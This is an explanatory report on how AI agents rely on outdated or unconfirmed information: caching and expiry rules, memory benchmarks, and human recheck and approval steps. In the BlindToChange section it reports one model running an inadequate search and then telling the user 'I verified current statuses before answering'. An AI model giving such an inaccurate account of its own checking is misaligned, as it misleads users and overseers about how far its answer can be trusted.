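# Human intervention when an AI system relies on stale or unverified information

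## What stale and unverified information are, and how a system can intervene

Stale information was correct when somebody recorded it, but the world has since changed or a newer record has replaced it. Unverified information may be true, but nobody has confirmed it against a suitable source. Both are common in ordinary office records, and they have become a research subject in AI largely because of agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. An agent can pay a claim or place an order itself, so it can commit money based on an outdated figure before anyone has looked at it.

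Having a person check the information first, the obvious remedy, can still let errors through. In the Minab school strike, for example, an outdated record passed human review. How well a check works depends heavily on what happens before and after the person gets involved.

### Stale, unverified, superseded and false

Database researchers developed much of the vocabulary before language models arrived. Heinrich and Hristova (2014), in *A Fuzzy Metric for Currency in the Context of Big Data*, define the currency of a stored value as the match between a previously correct value and its real-world counterpart, which may have changed since. This definition excludes values that were wrong from the start, such as a price that a clerk mistyped. A freshness check, which tests whether information is recent enough for its intended use, will not detect such an error, but a verification check, which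 tests whether a suitable source supports the claim, may detect it.

The meaning of "timeliness" also varies in this literature. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which summarises the international standard ISO/IEC 25012, treats timeliness as separate from accuracy and defines it as how soon data become available after an event. In *A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2019), it means either how current data are for the task at hand or the probability that a value is still up to date. A good timeliness score may therefore not show whether the data are stale today.

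Age alone is a weak guide to whether information is stale. Heinrich and Hristova combine it with a decline rate, the average percentage of values of a given kind that go out of date in a year. News about one day's stock-market movements has a high decline rate. A text naming the sitting US president has a much lower one, since the answer could change after four years and must change after eight. A supplier's address may still be right after ten years. New information can also be unverified, such as a note from this morning that a caller promised delivery on Friday. The intended use matters too. *ISO 5259*, a summary of international data-quality definitions, describes currentness as data being of the right age "in a specific context of use". Last month's price is probably fine for a rough budget but may not be good enough for an order.

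Unverified information is not necessarily false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) defines a rumour as a circulating item that is unverified when posted, and objects to work that treats rumours as false by definition. Of the 330 Twitter rumours studied in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), 159 turned out true, 68 turned out false and 103 were never resolved. A system that discarded every unconfirmed report would have lost more than twice as many true ones as false ones. The median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one over fourteen, so a two-hour wait would have confirmed about half of the true reports while most of the false ones were still unresolved. These proportions come from Twitter a decade ago and should not be applied to a company's price data, but the distinction between unverified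 and false still applies there.

A superseded record is one that a newer authoritative record on the same question has replaced. This often accompanies a change in the world, but either can happen without the other. When a shop shuts, its listing is stale even if no one ever files a new one. Conversely, a record can be superseded when nothing relevant has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to promote a data snapshot that it has read as validated. The record moves from version 17 to version 18 if someone adds an audit entry, which leaves the snapshot as fit for promotion as before, or if a validation fails, which makes promotion unsafe. Either change supersedes the agent's copy, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop.

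A memory can be stale even when its source link is correct. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) distinguishes an agent's one-line memory, the archived record it came from, and the current record, meaning whichever record now has authority on the question. The link between memory and archive will always be correct, because the memory came from that archive. Whether the memory is stale depends on how its content compares with the current record.

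Stale information can make an agent too cautious as well as too bold. In one of Nakayashiki's scenarios, an agent making a purchase inherits a warning that a low-cost vendor's deliveries are unreliable, but the warning was withdrawn after two later quarters of delivery data. The agent holds six memories and may open the records behind two of them. In a corrected run of the experiment, six models chose the vendor approved in the current record 36 times in 150 trials. When the experimenter assigned one of the two lookups to that vendor's record, they chose it 146 times in 150. One lookup was enough to find the correction in both conditions. Nakayashiki wrote the scenario and knew which record was decisive, so the figures show how much a missed lookup can affect the choice, but not how often real memories go stale.

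### Where it enters an AI system

Some of the old information is in the model itself, because a language model learns from text that ends at some date. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page for that model, lists June 2026 as both the end of the training data and the reliable knowledge cutoff (the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable). Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so it was at least two months behind on its first day. An older model on the same page, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a cutoff of February 2025.

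Web search closes that gap only if the agent searches for the right thing. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a Normandy itinerary with search switched on. The model recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open. The museum is closed until October 2027, which the same model easily found when the researchers asked about it by name.

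A search may not reach the live web. AWS's *Web Search* documentation describes search and fetch operations that run by default on a stored snapshot of web content. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* describes a service that draws on indexed and cached pages, and its results may not show when a page was copied. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation warns that cached content may not be the latest version at the address. Each result carries a timestamp showing when the page was retrieved, but the facts on the page can be much older.

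*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a case in which Claude linked the correct page of Slack's documentation but reported outdated limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The writer opened the page and found limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Other models gave the same old figures when the writer asked again, most likely because every attempt used the same cached copy, so their agreement didn't confirm that the figures were current.

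A system can also retrieve a stale passage when a current one is available. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and give those to the model. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, gives the example of a store that contains "the service runs on port 8000" and, added after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". Both sentences match a question about the port almost perfectly, so the system can't use resemblance to pick the current one. In *StaleBench* (2026), which used real facts, retrieval by similarity returned the stale version 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

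An agent's stored memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, can go out of date even when nothing in the text contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change how the assistant answers the next question about commuting. In another example, an old conversation says the user lives in Seattle, but the user is now setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. Rules based on dates won't reliably find such cases, because a user can break a leg the day after the assistant stores the note about cycling.

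Operational databases, the live systems in which a business keeps its orders and accounts, can also mislead an agent. Zheng and colleagues list several ways this happens. Copies of a database lag behind the original, and other people or programs change a record while the agent is still planning. A reply can also time out after the database has made a change, so the agent doesn't know the change went through and may make it again. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the policy limit on an insurance claim changes after the agent has read it. The right payment is the smaller of the current policy limit and the claim minus the deductible, so an agent that reads the limit only once can approve the wrong sum even if its arithmetic is correct.

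The last entry point is the human approval itself. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles insurance claims and needs a senior reviewer only for payouts of $5,000 or more. The agent approves a $4,800 claim on its own, but before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but no longer covers the case. A person's approval can also become stale, meaning that it is still on file although the facts or the action it covered have changed. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether the action was acceptable at the time of the check from whether the approval still holds at the time of use. A signature on file shows that the action was acceptable when it was checked, but people can easily mistake it for evidence that the approval still holds.

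### The chain of intervention

Wherever the old information came in, a system should respond in much the same order: detect, cross-check, decide, pause, get a human recheck, resume, and correct the source record. Bhadane and colleagues specify a similar sequence for claims and underwriting. Two of them give addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest, and their test is a scripted replay of 42 cases, so their paper is more useful as a design than as evidence that the sequence works in production.

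Suppose a company uses an agent to reorder parts, and the agent is about to place an order using a price sheet recorded 40 days ago.

To detect stale information, the system first runs a freshness check, which compares the sheet's date with the company's expiry limit for prices. This limit, which engineers call the time to live, is the age after which nobody may use a price without checking it again. The sheet is past the limit, so the company no longer vouches for the price, though it may still be correct. If the sheet had come from a phone call that nobody followed up, a verification check would have flagged it on the first day.

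The next step is a cross-check, an automatic comparison with a newer or independent source. Here the system fetches the supplier's current price list. If the two prices had matched, the order could have gone ahead without human involvement. A match with a second company database that copied its price from the same sheet would not have confirmed the price. In this case the supplier's list shows a higher price, and the system can't determine whether the company's contract still protects the old one.

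Fetching the newer value for the agent seems to work better than telling it to be careful, though the evidence is one small experiment. Kadu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 book clinic sessions whose location changed after the agent had read it. The agent succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page added nothing, 2 when it added a reminder to verify with a link to the source, and 15 when it displayed the current location. In the insurance test, the same model rechecked without prompting and got 10 out of 10, so reminders aren't always needed, but it would be rash to rely on a reminder in a purchasing process.

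Now the system has to decide whether to proceed, check again or ask a person. That depends on how the cost of a wrong order compares with the cost of a delay, and on whether the company could cancel the order afterwards. A later section works through this decision with figures. Suppose the supplier doesn't accept cancellations and only a buyer can interpret the contract. The system then escalates by passing the decision to the buyer, and it pauses the order. The pause has to stop the ordering tool from sending the order, which a warning in a chat window wouldn't do.

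The buyer then does a human recheck, examining the information behind the proposed action before it happens. The recheck depends heavily on what the buyer is shown. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent summarizes three separate exceptions to an insurer's guidelines as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves from the summary. A buyer who gets a message reading "price confirmed, approve?" also lacks the details needed to judge the action. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes the buyer likely to approve anyway. So the buyer should have the old sheet with its date, the new list and the contract on the screen, and be free to call the supplier. Here, the buyer finds that the contract price has lapsed and approves the order at the new price.

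The supplier may change the price again or sell out while the buyer is reading, so the system rechecks the facts behind the approval immediately before releasing the order. If any of them has changed, the buyer's approval is stale and the order goes back on hold. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, the old approval stays invalid even if a value changes and then changes back, and the controller has to decide again.

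The price sheet in the database still shows the old price. Someone has to enter the new price, mark the old sheet as superseded, and track down the copies in caches and agent memories. This is the easiest step to skip, because the order has gone out and everyone involved is satisfied. If they skip it, the next agent to buy from this supplier will start from the same outdated sheet.

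## Detecting old information from dates, expiry limits and versions

The freshness check on the 40-day-old price sheet needs no judgement from a model, so it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it is only as reliable as the date it uses, and a single price can have four different dates.

### Four dates for one fact

Suppose the agent places its order on 19 April, the company's expiry limit for prices is 30 days, and a buyer phoned the supplier earlier that month to confirm the price.

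| Date | In the example | Age on 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| When the fact became true | The supplier's price took effect on 1 March | 49 days |
| When someone recorded it | A clerk entered it on 10 March | 40 days |
| When someone last confirmed it | The buyer phoned the supplier on 2 April | 17 days |
| When the agent retrieved it | The agent read the record on 19 April | 0 days |

The price has expired if the limit is counted from the recording date, but it has 13 days left if the limit is counted from the phone call. If the limit is counted from retrieval, the price will never expire, because every read restarts the count. An expiry limit should usually be counted from the date of last confirmation, provided the buyer confirmed the price with a suitable source, or from the recording date if nobody has confirmed it. The date a price took effect is a poor guide, since a price from 2019 may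 still be current.

Software for agents can mix these dates up. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system that stores when an event happened, when the system first stored the fact and when any property of the record last changed. Its recency score uses a fourth date, when the fact was last used, so that useful facts don't lose rank as they age. An outdated price that the agent reads every day would therefore keep scoring as recent. The modification date can also mislead, because adding a label to the record makes the price look newly updated. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the date from which a fact counts as true is typically the time of the conversation. If a user mentions today where she lived in 2015, the memory may record her as living there from today.

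That last system is "bitemporal", which means that it keeps one timeline for when a fact was true and another for when the database held it. Suppose the database listed a price of $12 in March and lists $14 in April. Either the supplier raised the price or a clerk corrected a typing error. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that a single timeline can't distinguish a change in the world from a later correction. Someone should review the March orders only if the $12 price was an error.

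*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each memory four timestamps across two timelines: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when it was recorded and when it was superseded. None of them shows when anyone last confirmed the fact. The end date can also be wrong. ElephantBroker ends the old fact when the system stores the new one, so if a clerk takes nine days to enter a price rise, the record shows the old price as valid for nine days too long.

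### The web's freshness rule

Web caches, which store copies of pages so that they can answer without going back to the server, follow a published rule for this. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *RFC 9111*, the internet standard for HTTP caching, define a stored response as fresh under one condition:

freshness lifetime > current age

The lifetime normally comes from the server. A page sent with "max-age=3600" has a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, or one hour. If the server gives no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that last changed 100 days ago would get 10 days. This estimate works badly for pages that change on a fixed schedule. A price list that the supplier revises every January would get its longest lifetime in late December, just before it goes out of date.

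A response's current age is the time since the original server generated or last confirmed it, including time spent in other caches. Suppose a cache receives a page with a 3,600-second limit from another cache that reports its age as 600 seconds, and the request takes 2 seconds. After the cache has held the page for 2,000 seconds, it calculates the age as 600 + 2 + 2,000 = 2,602 seconds, which is under the limit. After 3,000 seconds, the age is 3,602 seconds and the page has expired. A cache that counted only from the page's arrival would keep using it for another ten minutes.

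In the standard, an expired response is "stale" even if the page hasn't changed. "Expired" is clearer here because the content may still be correct. Servers can label each version of a page with an entity tag, or ETag. To check its copy, the cache sends the tag back and requests the page only if the version has changed. If it hasn't, the server replies with the code 304, "Not Modified", without resending the page, and the cache can reuse its copy with the age reset. If it has, the server sends the new page. When there is no tag, the cache can use the date of last modification instead.

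A server can also mark a response "must-revalidate", which forbids the cache from using it after expiry without confirming with the server that it is still valid. If the cache can't reach the server, it has to return an error. Fielding and colleagues reserve the instruction for cases where a missed check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. An agent's purchase order seems similar enough to deserve the same treatment.

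A matching tag doesn't always mean identical data. *Re: ETags, If-Match and database versions*, a message on a W3C mailing list, quotes the companion standard as saying that caches may rely on "weak" tags, which can still match after the data changes. Many websites don't support conditional requests at all. For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) sent such requests to live sites. Only 11.3% of the servers returned a 304, and the average request took 565 milliseconds.

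Versions are more dependable inside a company, which can number its own records. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a software registry in which each verification result belongs to one exact version of an object. A pass for version 4 doesn't cover version 5, even if someone ran the check an hour ago. A date-based limit would probably have accepted version 5 because the check was recent. The system can also compare versions again when it acts, which matters when a person's approval is involved.

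### Expiry limits for facts that change at different speeds

A single expiry limit for all content would be too long for share prices and too short for programming manuals. In *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose separate limits based on how quickly each kind of content changes. They put the rate of change for code patterns at 0.01% a day and suggest keeping those answers for seven days. For share prices, news and weather, they put the rate at 80% an hour, and their limit for financial data is five minutes. These are best read as round planning figures, but they show that even a short limit can give little protection, since at a steady 80% an hour about one answer in eight would have changed within five minutes.

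With any expiry limit, a system will flag some facts that are still correct and accept some that have already changed. Suppose each of 100 prices has a 1% chance of changing on any day. With a 30-day limit, about 26 will have changed by the time the system flags them, and it will have treated those as current until then. It will also flag the other 74, which are still correct. With a seven-day limit, only about 7 will have changed, but about 93 of the 100 flags will be false alarms, and the company will have to check prices more than four times as often. The limit should therefore depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

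Mansoor and colleagues estimated how quickly real web pages change by fetching pages from web searches for 8,072 questions, then fetching them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days. They used these changes to calculate a half-life for each kind of question, the time in which half of the content would be expected to change. The last column below is calculated from their half-lives, assuming a constant rate of change.

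| Kind of question | Half-life | Time until a tenth has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 3.3 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 2.4 days |
| Financial and news facts | 15 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 27 minutes |

For traffic, weather and live streams the researchers assumed a half-life of 30 seconds, because they had too few observations to fit one.

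The researchers counted any change to a page's main text, including a rotating banner or a view counter, so pages about historical facts registered as changing every few weeks even though the facts don't change that often. They used a small language model to judge 396 of the changes, and it classified only 34.3% as affecting the correct answer. The model's judgements may be rough, but an expiry limit fitted to page edits will clearly flag many facts that still hold.

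The opposite error was harder to see in their data. Live scoreboards blocked the automated requests, so the fastest-changing class of pages at first appeared to change more slowly than the class below it. A company that sets expiry limits from its own logs could make the same mistake if the source that changes most often is also the one it most often fails to read.

In Mansoor and colleagues' simulation of a cache after 24 hours, a system with a fixed limit for each class still relied on changed pages in 14.9% of the cases where it reused an answer. Their own system, which estimates the probability that the content has changed, reduced this to 3.3% with a simple formula and 0.1% with a trained model, and it also saved more searches. They designed both the system and the test, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

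### AI search services that reuse old pages

A publisher's expiry limit works only if whoever holds the copy applies it. Chen, Canini and colleagues reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (November 2026) that several large AI search services mostly don't apply these limits. They tested the programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, along with consumer apps, between 15 September and 10 November.

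The researchers ran two websites, one behind the delivery network Cloudflare and one served directly, and logged every request. Each test page contained codes that a model couldn't guess. They asked a service about one code, which made it fetch the page, and later asked about a different code on the same page. A correct second answer with no new request in the log meant the service had kept a copy. To see whether the publisher's instructions mattered, they served the page under 19 cache settings and repeated the question at intervals from 2.5 to 80 minutes.

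OpenAI reused its copy of a page for about 30 minutes under every setting. xAI never refetched a page during the test, even when the setting prohibited storage. Anthropic did the same until mid-October, but from 17 October it refetched pages marked "no-store" each time while still reusing pages under the other settings. None of the three sent a request to check whether the version had changed. Google's API downloaded the page again for every question, but the researchers managed only a few such tests, on an older Gemini model.

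The apps varied more. Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat reused pages in every trial, including pages fetched for another account. Gemini reused them only within the same account, Grok did so inconsistently, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's API began giving updated answers in about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. But in about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers, the service had just downloaded the new version and still quoted the old one. The researchers suspect that the tool answers from its stored copy and saves the new download for the next question, though they can't inspect it directly. If so, the date of the latest download would make the answer look newer than it is.

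After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's API also kept reporting it as broken for the whole test, up to about 11 hours.

These were new websites that the researchers owned, and services may treat established sites differently, so the researchers also used eight public counters whose values only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. They asked each service for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days, and recorded the true values every five minutes. They could then date an answer by finding when the counter had shown that value. For Anthropic, they used the fetch time that its API reports.

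| API | Typical median lag on the public counters |
|---|---|
| Google | Near zero |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour |
| xAI | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours |

The publishers' cache settings made no visible difference here either. Some answers were also much older than the medians. In most rounds on one counter, Anthropic used a copy that was more than ten days old, even though the page was marked "no-store". When Google's fetch had failed, its answers were sometimes up to about 60 hours behind, so its near-zero median doesn't guarantee that any single answer is current.

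Counters are easy to date, but ordinary pages were much harder. For 90 frequently changing homepages, the researchers asked each service to quote the words after a fixed line. They asked once with the normal address and once with a random tag added to it, which forced a new fetch. If the tagged answer matched the live page and the normal one didn't, they labelled the normal answer stale.

Anthropic's reported fetch times made it possible to test this label, and it did poorly. Its precision was 76%, so about a quarter of the answers it marked as stale weren't, and its recall was 50%, so it missed half of the stale ones. To see how much was noise, the researchers also counted the reverse result, in which the normal answer matched and the freshly fetched one didn't, since an old copy can't cause that.

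| API | Answers labelled stale | Reverse results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 3 |
| xAI | 12 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 9 |
| Google | 17 | 13 |

Only Anthropic's difference is too large to attribute to chance. Google's 17 "stale" answers probably reflect misquotation more than old copies, given how current it was on the counters. Someone who checks an AI answer against the live page will have the same difficulty, because a mismatch may come from an old copy, a misquotation or a page that changed a minute ago.

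The fetch time was far more informative. For the normal addresses, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. The researchers got this date from only one of the four APIs, Anthropic's, which also lets developers request a fresh copy. A system that buys search results from a service with no fetch time should treat their age as unknown, even if it has only just received them.

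### What a date cannot reveal

A wrong record can pass all of these checks. Suppose the clerk typed $12 when the supplier's price was $21, and the company later moves its records to a new database. If the new system dates each record from the move, the wrong price will look recent. IBM's *What is stale data?* describes the time between last update and use as the simplest measure of staleness, and the move resets that measure for every record. An agent also resets the date when it summarises its old notes into a new one. Copies should keep the original record's confirmation date so that copying doesn't make an error look newer, but finding the error would still take a verification check.

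A date also can't show that a record has been cancelled elsewhere, and neither can a correct source link. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable to its source after the booking has been cancelled.

Nakayashiki's purchasing experiment has the same problem by design. The agent's memory came from a record dated day 31, and the agent made its decision on day 79. In one version, a newer record had replaced the source on day 68, and in the other nothing had changed. The memory had the same wording and age, 48 days, in both versions, so any expiry limit would have treated them alike.

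## Whether AI models notice that their information is out of date

AI models only sometimes notice changes that dates and version numbers don't reveal. Claude Opus 5 did so in the insurance test, but without help it missed every change of clinic location. Larger tests of other models gave equally mixed results.

### Finding a change when asked and looking for one unprompted

Phukan and colleagues designed BlindToChange to measure whether models look for a change that nobody has mentioned. From Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, they took 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. These events came after the latest training cutoff reported by the models' providers. For each event they wrote a direct and an indirect question. The painter David Hockney, for example, died on 11 June. The direct question is whether he is alive. In the indirect question,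 a gallery wants to commission a new landscape from a veteran British artist known for drawing on an iPad. The question doesn't name Hockney, but he was the obvious choice until his death.

A model might leave Hockney out even without searching. To rule this out, the researchers first asked the model each indirect question three times with search off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. They then turned search on and used up to 200 questions per model for each kind of event. If the model no longer recommended the person, search was the likely reason. Another model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human grader on at least 98.5% of those the researchers checked.

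These are the results for deaths when all eight models used the same search tool. "Low effort" meant that reasoning was off, except for Gemini, which has a low setting.

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort | Indirect, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94.5% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
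| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 78.0% | No result |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 77.5% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 75.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 60.0% | 26.5% |

At high effort, every model nearly always found the death when asked about it, but Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a dead person in 40% of the indirect cases. With the providers' own search tools, which ordinary users get, the median drop from direct to indirect questions was still 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The ranking in the table is only rough because each model had its own set of questions. On 200 questions that five of the models shared, GPT-5.4 still came first with 90.5% and Gemini last with 72.0%.

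The models did better on departures from office, with indirect scores between 83.5% and 94.0% at high effort using the shared tool. The researchers suspect that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change often.

Most of the failures on questions about deaths happened because the model didn't search. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these questions, while no other model skipped searching for more than 8%. When it ran two or more searches, it was right 78% of the time, which is close to the other models. Extra reasoning helped because it reduced the failures in which a model made no relevant search. These fell by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

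Qwen3.7-Max searched for Hockney's iPad landscapes, read about an auction of them, and recommended him for the commission, even though it answered correctly when asked whether he was alive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to check whether Ed Iskenderian, a hot-rod builder who died in February 2026, was still alive, but it searched for "alive 2025" and found reports of his 104th birthday. It then recommended him and wrote, "I verified current statuses before answering." A user could not tell from that sentence that the check was inadequate.

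A model can also repeat outdated information after its search finds the current facts. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a Wikipedia sentence giving 2026 as the end of Viktor Orbán's time as Hungary's prime minister, but still listed him as the sitting prime minister.

### Why an instruction to verify everything scales poorly

The prompt in the shared-tool test included the current date, the model's training cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering if a fact might have changed. The instruction often had no effect, probably because a request for a gallery commission doesn't look like a question about a changeable fact.

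A broader instruction would tell the model to verify every fact its answer relies on. Phukan and colleagues didn't test this. They expect it to help, but argue that the amount of checking grows quickly. For example, an answer that recommends a speaker relies on the unstated assumption that the speaker is alive. The model would have to list all such assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and start again with a replacement whenever a candidate fails.

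If a user asks an AI agent to suggest five speakers, each suggestion assumes that the person is alive, still has the same job, still works on the topic and can travel. The agent would need 20 checks to verify all of this. If two people fail, their replacements need eight more checks and may fail too. An agent that can make only a limited number of checks couldn't do this for every task.

A model that checks only the facts that change often could miss that someone has died. Any one person is unlikely to die in a given month, but a death rules out every recommendation of that person. The researchers therefore suggest considering both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it.

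Even a model that was good at noticing outdated information could check only the assumptions it had thought of. In the researchers' example, a drought drives the animals away from a popular wildlife reserve. A model planning a safari confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it, and the user sees hardly any wildlife.

### Timestamps as a hint

Telling the model how much time has passed would take much less work than checking everything. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation. The researchers varied the time before the user's next question, and at least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had already found.

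The score averages how often a model checked again when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always checks again gets 50%, the same as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, and without timestamps the models did about as well as chance. Reminders in the prompt had limited effect for most models, while further training on such cases worked better. These were 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

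Timestamps can also mislead models. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry with the right meeting room and an outdated note with the wrong one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note, but followed it every time once the researchers added enough cues, such as a later date, to make it look current. A database move that resets every record's date could create that cue by accident. Tests on models this small are weak evidence of how the models a company would trust with purchasing would behave, although the larger models in this test relied more on the misleading date.

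### Recognising an outdated memory and still acting on it

In BlindToChange, the model has to find the new fact, whereas the STALE benchmark by Chao and colleagues puts it in the conversation history. Each of the 400 scenarios has a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), and only two of the sessions are relevant.

One of their worked examples is a fuller version of the cycling case. The user says, "I love my daily 10-mile bike ride to the office." Some time later, the user complains that a doctor wants a leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The new message is about the user's health, but it also makes a second stored fact invalid, namely how the user gets to work. The researchers then put three questions to the model in separate sessions:

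- **Direct question:** Does the user still commute to the office by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user enjoys the daily ride, which scenic new route could they take tomorrow?
- **Everyday request:** The user has to be at the office for a meeting tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there?

A good answer to the everyday request might suggest a taxi, even though the question doesn't mention a bike or a leg. The benchmark has 1,200 questions, three for each scenario.

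In half of the scenarios, the change undermines a different fact, as the cast does here. In the other half, it concerns the same fact, as in the earlier move from Seattle to Portland. Each pair in the table shows the same-fact score on the left and the different-fact score on the right.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |
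| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

A model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still act on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, recognised the outdated memory in the same-fact scenarios 92% of the time when asked directly, but it handled only 71% of the everyday requests correctly and rejected only 30% of the false premises. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 76% on direct questions to 39% on everyday requests.

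The false-premise scores are hard to interpret. A real user who mentions a daily ride may have recovered from the leg injury, so going along with the premise could be reasonable. The everyday requests are closer to ordinary use, but their grading was slightly harsh. In a sample that people also graded, the grading model rejected about one in six of the answers people accepted.

An AI system can retrieve new information and still fail to use it. LightMem, a memory add-on that ran on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new information for 67.8% of the everyday requests but still failed on 78.6% of those. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system said that the user now lived in Austin when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle.

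Other studies have also found that models can have current information and fail to use it. In the harder tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent's retrieved memories included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source models that had answered with an old value. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could still recover the updated value, so the models held the right information but failed to select it. In the models studied more closely, attention drifted towards the older values.

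CUPMEM, in the top row of the table, is Chao and colleagues' own attempt at a fix. When a new message arrives, a model decides whether each related memory should be kept, replaced, retired or marked as unknown. It also searches for memories about other parts of the user's life that the change could affect, such as transport after a leg injury. When the system answers, it treats only memories still marked active as current.

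With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But almost all of CUPMEM's lead over Gemini comes from the false premises, and it did worse than Gemini on everyday requests. It recognised the outdated fact about nine times in ten but acted correctly on the change less than half the time. *PACMI* (2026) describes a similar system that tracks which memories depend on which. Its stored memories became more accurate, but its final answers didn't improve significantly. Cleaning up stored memories is useful, but a person or another system still has to check the answers.

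### Auditing from stored facts to the draft answer

The usual way to check a draft answer is to list its claims and compare each one with the evidence. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, show why this often fails on everyday requests. A list of weekend ideas may assume that the user lives in Seattle without saying so, which leaves no false claim to check. When GPT-5.5 audited drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases with direct questions and 100% with false premises, but only 38% with everyday requests. When the researchers added worked examples or prompted it to reason step by step, the figure fell to 13%.

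Their definition of dependence makes the problem precise. A draft d depends on a stored fact if changing that fact would change the substance of the draft, whether or not the draft mentions it. Let Dep(d) be all the facts that the draft depends on, Stated(d) those that it mentions, and C the facts that have changed. A check of the draft's claims can find only

Stated(d) ∩ C

while the errors can lie anywhere in

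Dep(d) ∩ C

Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the other direction, starting from the changed facts and testing the draft against each one. In the weekend example, it retrieves dated statements from the history and builds a timeline, which shows that the user moved from Seattle to Austin. It then checks the draft against the user's current city and finds that the ideas only make sense in Seattle.

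Before the draft is rewritten, a model has to propose the change and quote both the old value and the new one. Ordinary code checks that each quotation matches a single stored entry and that the new entry has the later date. If both checks pass, the system rewrites the list for Austin and mentions the correction. If the current value is unclear, it answers and asks the user to confirm.

The best evidence for auditing from stored facts instead of from the draft's claims comes from a development test that included only the relevant chats. Auditing from stored facts raised the score on everyday requests by 31.5 points, while auditing the draft's claims scored about the same as no audit.

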